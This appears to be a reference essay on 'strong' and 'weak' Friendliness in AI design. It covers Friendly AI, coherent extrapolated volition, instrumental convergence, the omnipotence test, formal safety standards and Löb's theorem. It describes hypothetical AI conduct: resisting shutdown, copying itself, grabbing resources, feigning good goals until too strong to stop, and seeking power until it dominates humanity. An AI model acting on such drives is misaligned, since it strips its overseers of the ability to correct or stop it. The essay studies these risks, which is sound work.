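# Strong and Weak Friendliness in AI Design

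## Background: what "Friendly AI" meant

A Friendly AI is a superintelligence that reliably produces good outcomes for humanity. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, coined the term "Friendly AI", and people on internet forums later began to speak of "strong" and "weak" Friendliness. Roughly, a strongly Friendly AI would bring about what people value however powerful it became, while a weakly Friendly one would only avoid catastrophe or do some good within stated limits. No founding paper defines the two phrases, and forum writers use them in different ways. Both phrases grew out of an older debate about what Friendliness would require.

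### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. The definition specifies how the AI behaves but not what produces the behaviour, so an AI with nothing like human feelings of friendship could qualify. It also covers every system that can make such plans, including systems far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it might work very well for a time and then fail completely.

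He defined Friendly behaviour only loosely. One of his summaries was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he meant for human readers and not as an instruction to a machine. He described the ideal more clearly. A perfectly Friendly AI in charge of a city's traffic would do whatever is best for a traffic controller to do, and if it were in charge of all the matter in a solar system, it would do what is best there. A "truly perfect" one would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well meant. In the same discussion he mentioned both "sufficiently Friendly" and "maximally Friendly" behaviour, an early hint of the weak and strong standards, but he did not develop the contrast.

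The capital F marks a technical sense. According to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, a Friendly AI need not be personable or even sentient, and an Unfriendly one need not be hostile. The entry also leaves many systems outside both categories, such as AIs too weak to count as superintelligences and question-answering systems whose effects depend on who uses them. Many candidates for weak Friendliness would therefore not originally have been called Friendly.

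Contributors to the entry argued over whether a good result is enough to make an AI Friendly. One of them imagined an AI that tosses a fair coin, destroys humanity on heads, and solves a mathematical conjecture on tails. If the coin lands tails, the effect is good, but it seems silly to call the AI Friendly. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, replied that a system should be judged by what one expects of it rather than by what happened. The two agreed on this. Friendliness is a property of the design, and someone has to be able to assess it before turning the AI on.

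MIRI dropped the term "Friendly AI" in late 2014. In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a commenter from the institute recalls that drafts of its research agenda still said "Friendly AI" on 23 October but said "aligned AI" by 20 November. The commenter credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with suggesting the new word, but Russell denied coining it when another participant asked him in person. A second thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the name to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in Russell's November 2014 essay and dates its real spread to 2018. MIRI's staff left out "value" so that people would not mistake learning human values for the whole problem. "Alignment" now covers aims as modest as getting a system to do what its user intends, which is one reason the older term remains useful for the more demanding idea.

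### Why the problem concerned superintelligence

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a mind much cleverer than ours need not be wiser or kinder. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) explain in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that this is because the search for effective plans can serve any goal. They add that intelligence and morality don't reliably go together even among humans, since some clever people are immoral and some unintelligent people are thoroughly decent. The thesis is only about which minds are possible and does not predict which goals developers will in fact produce.

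The resource-seeking argument gives a reason to think that an AI indifferent to people would not leave them alone. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things only because they help it win at chess. It can't win games if it is switched off, it needs computing power to run its algorithms, and, as *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out, it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Bostrom generalised the point as instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate ones because those help with almost any goal. Since human survival also takes energy and materials, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010),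 in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, located the danger in competition for these resources and not in malice.

Philosophers have since attacked this argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that its defenders tend to run together:

- power would help a wide range of agents reach their goals;
- a wide range of agents would therefore pursue power;
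- they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim supports the fear of catastrophe, and the first claim does not establish the last. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand morality well enough to avoid the cruder disasters. When asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons.

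The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence against the orthogonality thesis, which is about what a system would pursue. The exchange only shows what a model understands and how it answers a hypothetical question. The bank robbery is a better objection, because it shows that an AI won't necessarily take power at our expense just because power is useful. But much of Yudkowsky's problem remains. People refrain from robbing banks because they value other things, and an AI would need similar scruples, strong enough to outweigh very large gains.

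Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to determine how much truth the argument holds by making it precise. Tarsney models an agent as an expected-utility maximiser, which assigns a number to each possible outcome and picks the course of action with the highest probability-weighted average. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws these numbers at random, favouring no outcome in advance. A goal is instrumentally convergent if such an agent would more likely than not pursue it. Power meets this criterion under several definitions of power. In many situations, though, none of these definitions can rank all the agent's options unless we know what the agent wants, which limits how much the result predicts. The result is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are the kind the Friendly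 AI writers had in mind.

They also thought humanity might get only one try. In a 1965 passage that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* quotes, the statistician I. J. Good had argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could start an "intelligence explosion" of ever better successors. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that if the right software arrives after hardware has become cheap and plentiful (a computing overhang), its owners could run enormous numbers of copies at once. Testing might not help much, because an AI with bad goals would have a motive to imitate a good one until it was too strong to stop. How fast this would happen was conjecture. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected rapid improvement, but conceded that the rate was hard to estimate and that returns might diminish after the easy gains.

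### Two technical problems

MIRI's FAQ divides the work of designing Friendly AI into two tasks. The first is to state a goal whose fulfilment would really be good, clearly enough that a superintelligence interprets it as the designers intended. The second is to build a general intelligence that pursues a given goal and keeps it while editing its own code to make itself smarter. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, listed three tasks, splitting the first into choosing something nice to do and finding a framework that would not wipe out the human species along the way. He considered goal preservation "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but by 2013 the FAQ said that building a stable, goal-directed intelligence was perhaps the primary difficulty.

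A powerful optimiser given a stated goal satisfies the words and ignores what the speaker took for granted. An AI that aims to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. One that aims to minimise suffering might kill everyone, since the dead do not suffer. Prohibitions have a similar problem. If a superintelligence is forbidden to cause harm, and "harm" means pain, it could rewire people so that they feel none. No list of forbidden acts would be long enough. MIRI compares this to a cake recipe made up only of things to leave out, such as avocados, the toaster and vegetables.

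Yudkowsky put the difficulty in a small piece of mathematics. Suppose that what people care about is a sum of many parts,

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

where x is a possible state of the world, each term measures one thing people value, and 245 stands for some large number. A programmer who writes ten moral principles into an AI supplies at best ten rough substitutes, V₁ to V₁₀. The terms from U₁₁ onwards then carry no weight, and an optimiser will sacrifice them whenever the sacrifice raises one of the ten even slightly. It might keep everyone from harm at the cost of their liberty. Yudkowsky grants that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, so the formula is an illustration and not a model of the mind.

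The FAQ uses a parable to show how teaching an AI its goal through examples instead could fail. Researchers train a program to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It does perfectly on the photographs they held back for testing, but poorly on new ones. All their pictures of tanks were taken on cloudy days and all their pictures of empty forest on sunny days, so the program had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, human judges could rate thousands of actions as right or wrong and still leave an AI with a principle that only happened to fit the ratings. A superintelligence might also soon change the world so much that the old cases gave little guidance.

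Keeping the goal looks easier at first. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that most goals should be stable, because an agent that wants something has a reason not to turn itself into an agent that wants something else. Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, would refuse a pill that made him want to. The argument assumes that the AI can correctly predict what each change will do to it, and it may have to make a million successive changes to its code without catastrophic effects. They hoped for strong guarantees about what the AI is trying to do, as distinct from what it achieves. Inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could show that it searched for winning positions, but not that it would beat Garry Kasparov. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, complicates proving such things about a system's own successors.

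### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known answer to the problem of stating a goal is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and start from that, so that no programmer has to list human values.

Yudkowsky begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means making corrections like this one and taking them further. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never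 justifies killing and would be horrified at himself once the hatred had faded. Killing Steve is then not part of his volition. The last condition is that people "had grown up farther together", because they form their views with other people rather than in isolation.

In a remark on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky explains that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open elsewhere. "Coherent" therefore does not imply that everyone's wishes agree on everything. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives an example of each case. Nearly everybody, after any amount of reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. But people might still disagree about the best pizza toppings after just as much reflection, so the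 AI should leave that choice to them.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) measures agreement by how strong and clear preferences are, as well as by how many people hold them. A weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely, with the AI calling a programmer or shutting itself down. Within days of drafting these rules, he stopped treating them as fixed parts of CEV's starting procedure and recast them as features of a pleasant world that CEV might choose.

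CEV is so indirect because people's moral views can be wrong. Muehlhauser and Bostrom observe that if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own values, the result would look tragic to us, and our descendants may well think the same of our values. CEV leaves room for people to discover that they were wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that they will like what they discover. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity proved selfish on reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declined to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who inspects the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it.

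The method of combining wishes can also do damage. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one bargaining scheme, in which the parties negotiate knowing that if talks fail, a person picked at random becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks fail, an ordinary person's expected outcome is at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand almost anything in exchange for restraint. A different starting point for the bargaining avoids this problem, but the flaw had been in a respectable proposal for years. Yudkowsky added that unaided humans probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway.

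### How much of human value an AI must share

The argument for requiring an AI to share all human values is that an AI that shares most of them could still ruin the future. In MIRI's example, a superintelligence without a humanlike taste for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it across the solar system. Yudkowsky concluded that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth.

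But this argument is about an AI that decides everything. Arbital itself recommends giving a first AI a limited task and saving CEV for a second. The paperclip example also suggests that a safe AI may not need to share all human values, since the wish not to be destroyed is far simpler and more widely shared than everything people want from life. Thorstad notes that an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned by the usual definitions, but nobody would need to fear it for that. Whether an AI can be safe without sharing all human values depends largely on whether people can tell a powerful AI to avoid catastrophe without first explaining most of what they care about, as they would have to for "harm".

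## What separates strong from weak Friendliness

### How forum writers used the words

OrphanWilde gave the fullest, and possibly the first, statement of the distinction in *Why Politics are Important to Less Wrong*, a LessWrong post from about 2013. OrphanWilde defined Strong Friendliness as a fully general set of human values that just about everyone could accept. Weak Friendliness would be less general, and perhaps only a plurality would accept it. OrphanWilde doubted that Strong Friendliness was possible, because people can't even agree on which values a political system should serve.

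Several commenters thought this was the wrong worry. Adele_L answered that political disagreement reflects the limits of human reasoning and is only weak evidence that Friendliness has no solution. Another commenter thought agreement was a side issue, since an AI that did whatever Queen Elizabeth II wanted might well produce an acceptable society. This commenter thought the hard part would be getting the AI to interpret her wishes as she meant them. OrphanWilde still doubted that even perfect reasoners with complete insight into their own minds would agree on first principles.

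In the same thread, a commenter called The Dao of Bayes gave "weak" another meaning. A weakly Friendly AI would act like a system operator, preventing catastrophes such as nuclear winter or the conversion of Earth into paperclips but leaving people to argue about gay rights and religion. A strongly Friendly AI would bring about the Singularity, a transformation of the world by superintelligence, and could also do people's taxes. Nearly everyone might accept an AI that only prevented nuclear winter, so it could be strong in OrphanWilde's sense but weak in The Dao of Bayes's.

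TimS, another participant, objected that such a minimal standard settles almost nothing. Louis XIV would also have opposed turning Earth into paperclips, but he and TimS would have agreed on little else. The Dao of Bayes could accept this, since a mistake about tax codes would not cause human extinction. TimS's other example is harder to answer. The Cold War greatly raised the risk of nuclear winter because two great powers were each rationally protecting their interests. An AI meant only to prevent nuclear winter might still have had to settle the conflict between them. RomeoStevens proposed that a weakly Friendly AI should at least achieve a society whose members consider their lives worthwhile, which requires much more than survival.

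Chris Hallquist had already complained about a similar confusion over "Friendly AI" itself in *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (Hallquist, 2012), which collected several definitions then in use. The Singularity Institute's website called an AI Friendly if its actions were beneficial on the whole. A paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term for AI systems "designed to be of low risk". A third definition, from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, required a stable and desirable utility function, meaning a fixed ranking of outcomes that people would be glad to see an AI pursue. An AI could easily meet one of these definitions and fail another, since a machine that does nothing is low-risk but not beneficial.

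Hallquist worried that writers who shifted between the broad and narrow meanings might never argue for the narrow one. Armstrong and his co-authors, for example, wrote that anyone who could design a friendly question-answering AI could probably design a friendly AI that wasn't restricted to answering questions. This doesn't follow if "friendly" only means low-risk, because the restriction may be what keeps the risk low. It makes more sense if "friendly" means having a safe utility function. Armstrong replied that he had stressed low risk because he thought survival was the real challenge and "all the nice stuff" would be easy to add afterwards.

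Later that year, Hallquist's *I think I've found the source of what's been bugging me about "Friendly AI"* distinguished an AI that makes a utopia from one that merely isn't a doomsday machine, and suggested calling them "utopia AI" and "safe AI". Hallquist traced the confusion between them to Yudkowsky's view that there are only three kinds of genies: those you can safely ask to do what you should wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. If that is right, any powerful AI that isn't a doomsday machine must be one that makes a utopia, so one word can cover both. Hallquist wasn't convinced. He argued that nobody is qualified to design a utopia, but people can recognise some changes as improvements and others as disasters, and he thought an AI with an equally rough understanding of human values might be possible.

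### Three scales

All these uses mix three scales: how much good the AI must do, how certain people must be that it will do so, and across what range of conditions this must hold.

The standards differ in how much good they require, from avoiding catastrophe, through lives worth living, to the best future anyone could achieve. They also need a measure of what counts as good. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes AI that aligns with people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These can easily conflict. An AI that served a smoker's revealed preferences would buy cigarettes, but one that served the smoker's interests probably wouldn't. The answer to OrphanWilde's question about who must accept the AI's values also determines whose good the AI counts.

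Certainty is a separate matter, as the coin-tossing AI shows, and people can disagree widely about how much of it a given argument provides. Holden Karnofsky, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, imagined that the Singularity Institute had an argument for its AI's Friendliness that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. If the institute then let the AI reshape the world as it saw fit, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AI would cause at more than 90%. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Still, a thoughtful outsider could see a reckless gamble in an AI that its designers considered almost certainly safe.

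The range covers the AI's power, the circumstances in which it works, and the changes it makes to itself. A chess program is harmless in part because it can only move chess pieces. The most demanding test on this scale concerns whether such a limit is a good enough reason to call an AI safe.

### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a wiki page last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the code would then produce a catastrophe, the designers should treat this as a bug, however unlikely such power may be, because their program in some sense "wanted" to hurt them and only lacked the knowledge and power to do so.

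Yudkowsky compares this to rocket software. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and make a rocket's engines explode. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, its engineers would conclude that the program handled some general case wrongly, and fix it. Yudkowsky also doubts that people can ever be extremely confident about how powerful an advanced AI is or how fast it could become more powerful, so he doesn't want its safety to depend on such estimates.

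The test changes how one would design an AI. An "omni-safe" AI would itself detect an unexpected gain in ability and pause until someone approved its use. Relying on programmers to notice the gain and press a pause button assumes that it will be slow enough for them to react. The AI would also choose only from kinds of plan that its users had approved, so that suddenly having many new options wouldn't lead it to do anything strange. It also wouldn't look for ways round its security measures. Yudkowsky counts such a search as a bug even if the designers strongly expect it to find nothing.

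He doesn't reject outside restraints. Designers could build an AI that doesn't want to open unapproved communication channels, and also put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the design fails.

The test is in one respect less demanding than it sounds, because an AI can pass by failing safely, for instance by saving its state and shutting down whenever something odd happens. Although the test covers an extreme range of situations, an AI could pass it without ever helping anyone.

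How much this test matters depends on how well developers can measure and limit an AI's power. If they can do both well, a limit may be enough. Engineers usually work this way, giving a bridge a load limit and keeping heavier lorries off it rather than requiring it to hold unlimited weight. But an AI might well seek more power if that helped it reach its goals, and what an advanced AI could do is far harder to measure reliably than the weight of a lorry.

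### A formal version

The following definitions are this reference's own, since the forum writers gave none this precise. Weak Friendliness has three parameters: a small probability δ, a limit C on the AI's capability, and a set E of environments. An AI is weakly Friendly if

P(the AI causes a catastrophe) ≤ δ, for every capability up to C and every environment in E.

Strong Friendliness has no such limits. Let Vₙ be the value of the outcome after the AI has modified itself n times, and let Vₙ* be the best value that any AI of the same capability could have achieved in the same environment. The AI is strongly Friendly if, for some small ε and δ,

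P(Vₙ ≥ Vₙ* − ε for every n) ≥ 1 − δ, at every capability and in every environment.

In words, the AI almost certainly comes within ε of the best feasible outcome, and keeps doing so no matter how powerful it becomes or how often it rewrites itself.

The words "for every n" have to be inside the probability because small risks accumulate over many self-modifications. If each modification independently had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that at least one of a million modifications would ruin them would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the designers would need to reduce the risk to about one in 100 million per modification.

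A strongly Friendly AI is also weakly Friendly, as long as ε is smaller than the loss from any catastrophe. An AI that causes a catastrophe could have done nothing instead, so it falls short of the best feasible outcome by at least the size of that loss. The reverse is not true, because a machine that nobody ever switches on is weakly Friendly with δ = 0 but does no good. To be worth building, a weakly Friendly AI must also be very likely to achieve some minimum amount of good, g.

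Several useful standards fall between the two:

| Standard | Good required | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | Capability up to C, environments in E |
| Useful weak | At least g | Capability up to C, environments in E |
| Omni-safe | None | Any capability and any environment |
| Near-best within limits | Within ε of the best feasible | Capability up to C, environments in E |
| Strong | Within ε of the best feasible | Any capability, any environment, any number of self-modifications |

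Each can be more or less strict about δ. They also can't be ranked on a single scale, because an omni-safe AI may do less good than a useful weak one but would stop at a level of power where the weak one may become dangerous.

The formulas show which limits a claim of safety depends on. The claim "This AI is safe" is incomplete until someone supplies δ, C and E. The formulas don't remove the philosophical difficulties, because someone still has to decide what V measures and what counts as a catastrophe. Someone also has to estimate the probabilities before the AI is running, and Karnofsky's estimates would have been very different from the institute's.

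### An AI asked to end malaria

Suppose malaria kills 600,000 people a year and some health ministries ask an AI to end it.

If the AI plans the delivery of bed nets, drugs and vaccines well enough to halve these deaths, it saves 300,000 people a year, which is a large but limited good. Zero malaria deaths would not necessarily be the best feasible outcome, since the AI might achieve it by forcing 50 million people to move away from the mosquitoes, which would be worse than the bed nets on most measures of value. And if the AI could cure every infectious disease, ending malaria alone would fall far short of the best feasible outcome, even though the AI did exactly what the ministries asked. Strong Friendliness is measured against everything the AI could have done for people, not against its instructions.

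Another difference is certainty. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths, about as many as malaria would cause in 13 years. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, or about five days of malaria deaths. So a ministry that would accept a 0.1% risk of failure in a vaccination campaign should not accept the same risk of catastrophe from the AI that plans it.

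Suppose the engineers can establish the one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but only for an AI that spends no more than $100 million a year, works in ten countries where they have tested it, and can't design living things. Within those limits the AI is weakly Friendly, with δ = 10⁻⁶. It is also useful, because it saves 300,000 people a year. Then it learns to design gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population and could wipe out a species of mosquito. This raises its chance of causing a catastrophe to 5%. The original guarantee is still true, but it no longer covers the ministries' AI, because that AI can now design living things.

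The engineers could make the AI stop and wait for approval whenever it gains a new ability. If that worked at every level of power, the AI would be omni-safe, and it would still save the same 300,000 people. Strong Friendliness would require much more. With ε at 1% of the best feasible value and δ at one in a million, the AI would have to come within 1% of that value with a probability of at least 99.9999%. It would have to do so whether it could only schedule bed net deliveries or could redesign every mosquito on Earth, even after a million rewrites of its own code.

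### Three routes to the strong standard

An AI can't come close to the best feasible outcome unless it can work out what is best. Wei Dai (2013), in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, considered this the main obstacle. Dai distinguished "AI safety", which means making sure that a particular AI doesn't cause a disaster, from "Friendly AI", which Dai thought meant something close to optimality. The aim of Friendly AI is to minimise "astronomical waste", roughly the value humanity would lose by using the universe's resources badly or not at all.

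An AI with this aim would need a complete moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter are valuable. That philosophy would depend on questions about consciousness, metaphysics and aesthetics. To avoid making bad decisions for eternity, the AI would also need answers in decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics. Dai described three ways to supply all this.

With normative AI, people solve the philosophical problems first and write the answers into the program. Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries without settling them. The designers would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might face until the end of the universe. Some are already known, such as what an agent should do if it can be copied, but there is no way to know what the others are.

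A black-box metaphilosophical AI would do philosophy by consulting the minds of one or more human philosophers, perhaps through detailed simulations of their brains, so nobody would need to understand what philosophical thinking consists of. ("Metaphilosophy" is the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.) Dai objects that people can't easily test or debug a process they don't understand. Some designs of this kind also require the AI to become superhumanly powerful before it can run the simulations. The designers couldn't safely test such an AI beforehand, and it might cause a disaster before it had learned any philosophy.

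One commenter thought this route was less mysterious than Dai made it sound. The commenter proposed that people develop brain simulation by ordinary means, test it in the usual way, and define the AI's goal in terms of a team of simulated researchers. The AI would then only have to care about what that team eventually concluded, and engineers could first test the AI with simpler programs in place of the team. Dai replied that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before accurate brain simulation, so the plan might come too late. The commenter agreed that waiting was risky but saw no more realistic plan.

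White-box metaphilosophical AI requires people to understand philosophical thinking well enough to write it down as an algorithm. Dai considered this perhaps the most promising route, mainly because so few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence against it, but there was no visible progress. Dai concluded that people probably couldn't solve these problems with high confidence until they became significantly smarter, and thought they should try to become smarter first.

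Some readers rejected the target. One, who leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, didn't accept that unused stars were a waste. Dai answered that preventing suffering on an astronomical scale would raise the same philosophical problems. That seems right, but the exchange also shows how much the best feasible outcome depends on the moral theory used to define it. Another reader, cousin_it, would have been happy with an AI that made people on Earth better off and left them the option of using the rest of the universe later. This is much less than strong Friendliness and postpones most of Dai's list, but the AI would still have to know what makes people better off and, as Dai pointed out, what to do about someone who wanted to run a private simulation of hell.

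### Newer standards

More recent writers have made similar distinctions under the name of alignment, but their labels don't always match the older ones. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) defines strong alignment as requiring an AI to understand what human values are, reason about agents' intentions, and represent the causal effects of actions. A weakly aligned system gives acceptable answers without this understanding. A system could respect privacy in the weak way, because its designers can list the kinds of personal data it must not reveal, but nobody can write such a list for dignity.

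Khamassi and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. All three gave sensible answers when a question mentioned dignity, such as whether a man had violated a beggar's dignity by spitting on the ground as he passed. They usually failed when the value at stake was only implicit, with one clear success, two mixed results and nine failures across four scenarios and three chatbots. Those models are long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from the results, but the distinction between strong and weak Friendliness doesn't depend on these tests.

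Understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for Friendliness. Khamassi and colleagues note that an aircraft's autopilot works without knowing that there are people on board, and that an AI meeting all three of their conditions could still rank values differently from people or intend to do harm. People who understand dignity have often denied it to other ethnic groups. Understanding probably matters most in situations that designers didn't foresee, where a list of private data is useless but an AI that knew why privacy matters might cope.

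Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that people should give up on perfect alignment. The name comes from bounded rationality, the idea that real agents with limited time and information look for good enough decisions. An AI has bounded alignment if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily optimal. Minai would expect no more of it than we expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

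The argument rests on a trade-off. Even a robot waiter would need autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, or it would constantly ask for instructions. But the same qualities would allow it to deceive, disobey and cause harm, and a lifetime of learning could wear away its initial good behaviour. That an AI could do harm doesn't show that it would, just as having the skill to kill a patient doesn't make a surgeon murderous. The point about learning is better, because it gives a reason why an AI's values might change, and strong Friendliness requires them to survive every change.

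Bounded alignment also shows how poorly the labels "strong" and "weak" carry over from one author to another. Minai offers it as a modest goal, but behaviour acceptable to almost everyone is close to what OrphanWilde called strong. The goal may also require too little certainty. An AI that makes a million decisions a day and gets 99.99% of them right still makes 100 unacceptable ones. That error rate might be fine for a waiter, but for an AI that could cause a catastrophe, it depends entirely on what the 100 decisions are, so the standard needs a separate and far stricter limit on disasters.

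The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a more detailed standard, based on two goals, in the 2025 opening essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Safety means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AIs seek power that their designers and users never intended them to have, until they dominate the planet and people are powerless or dead. Benefits means having access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do. People fail on the alignment problem if they lose Safety. They avoid it if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents and stay safe but can't safely use the agents' main abilities, perhaps because they can trust the agents only with mathematics. They solve it if they achieve both Safety and Benefits with agents whose main abilities they can safely use.

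Solving the problem in this sense demands more than weak Friendliness, since the AI has to be able to do a great deal of good, but much less than strong Friendliness. The AI need only be superintelligent, not as powerful as an AI could ever be. People need only have access to the benefits, so a dictatorship that used a perfectly obedient superintelligence for bad ends would still count as a solution. Carlsmith also doesn't require that safety last forever, or that developers who ensure it be able to keep up with reckless competitors. He calls the most demanding alternative "complete alignment", which means building AIs that fully share the values people would hold after ideal reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition is a goal of this kind.

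Carlsmith doubts that such an AI is necessary. The traditional case for it assumes that a superintelligence will pursue its long-term goals without any effective limit, that nobody will be able to correct it, and that even slightly wrong goals would then make the future worthless. Carlsmith does not take any of these assumptions for granted. People may be able to limit an AI's options, give it firm scruples such as a refusal to lie, and keep the ability to shut it down. Carlsmith also suggests that the demand for an AI that people could trust with unlimited power is an unneeded holdover from older ideas of the problem. This amounts to rejecting the omnipotence test as a requirement.

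Self-modification is harder to leave out. Carlsmith wants superintelligent AIs to help design the next generation safely, or to warn people if they can't. These AIs must therefore choose, from the options they actually have, to keep their successors safe and correctable, even if they don't share all human values. This requires less than a guarantee covering every possible change, but each generation's safety would still depend partly on the one before it.

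## How far strong Friendliness can be proved

An AI that rewrites its own code a million times must keep the risk of error at each step tiny. If it could prove that a rewrite would keep its goal, and the proof's assumptions were true, that rewrite would carry no such risk. Yudkowsky and his colleagues therefore asked whether an AI could prove that its successors would be safe.

### Löb's theorem

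In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled self-modification as an agent building a successor much like itself. They said such agents "tile" if each approves the construction of the next, so that the same goal repeats like tiles on a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, an agent in a purely logical setting trusts its successor when it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes such a proof very hard.

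Let T be a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, is an example. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ. Any system that can handle arithmetic can also express statements about its own proofs, and □φ stands for the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T already proves φ. This is surprising because anyone who relies on T presumably believes that everything it proves is true, yet T can't prove that about itself.

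The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and we add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ. It also proves that if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" creates no contradiction, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. T therefore contradicts "φ is false", so T proves φ.

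### Why an agent can't trust its equal

Suppose an agent A₁ has a goal G and takes an action only if it can prove in the system T that the action achieves G. It is considering whether to build A₀, a faster agent with the same goal, system and rule.

1. A₁ may build A₀ only if it can prove that whatever A₀ does will achieve G.
2. A₁ can read A₀'s code, so it can prove that A₀ will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b achieves G. If A₀ does b, then □(b → G).
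3. To conclude that b really does achieve G, A₁ needs to prove □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves b → G.
5. A₁ can therefore approve A₀ only by proving for itself, action by action, that everything A₀ might do achieves G.

This defeats the purpose of building A₀, which is supposed to find plans that A₁ couldn't. Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", an agent must be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

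A₁ can't avoid this problem by reasoning in a system that proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") for every sentence φ. Such a system would prove □φ → φ when φ is "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so A₁ could prove that every action achieves its goal, and would approve all of them.

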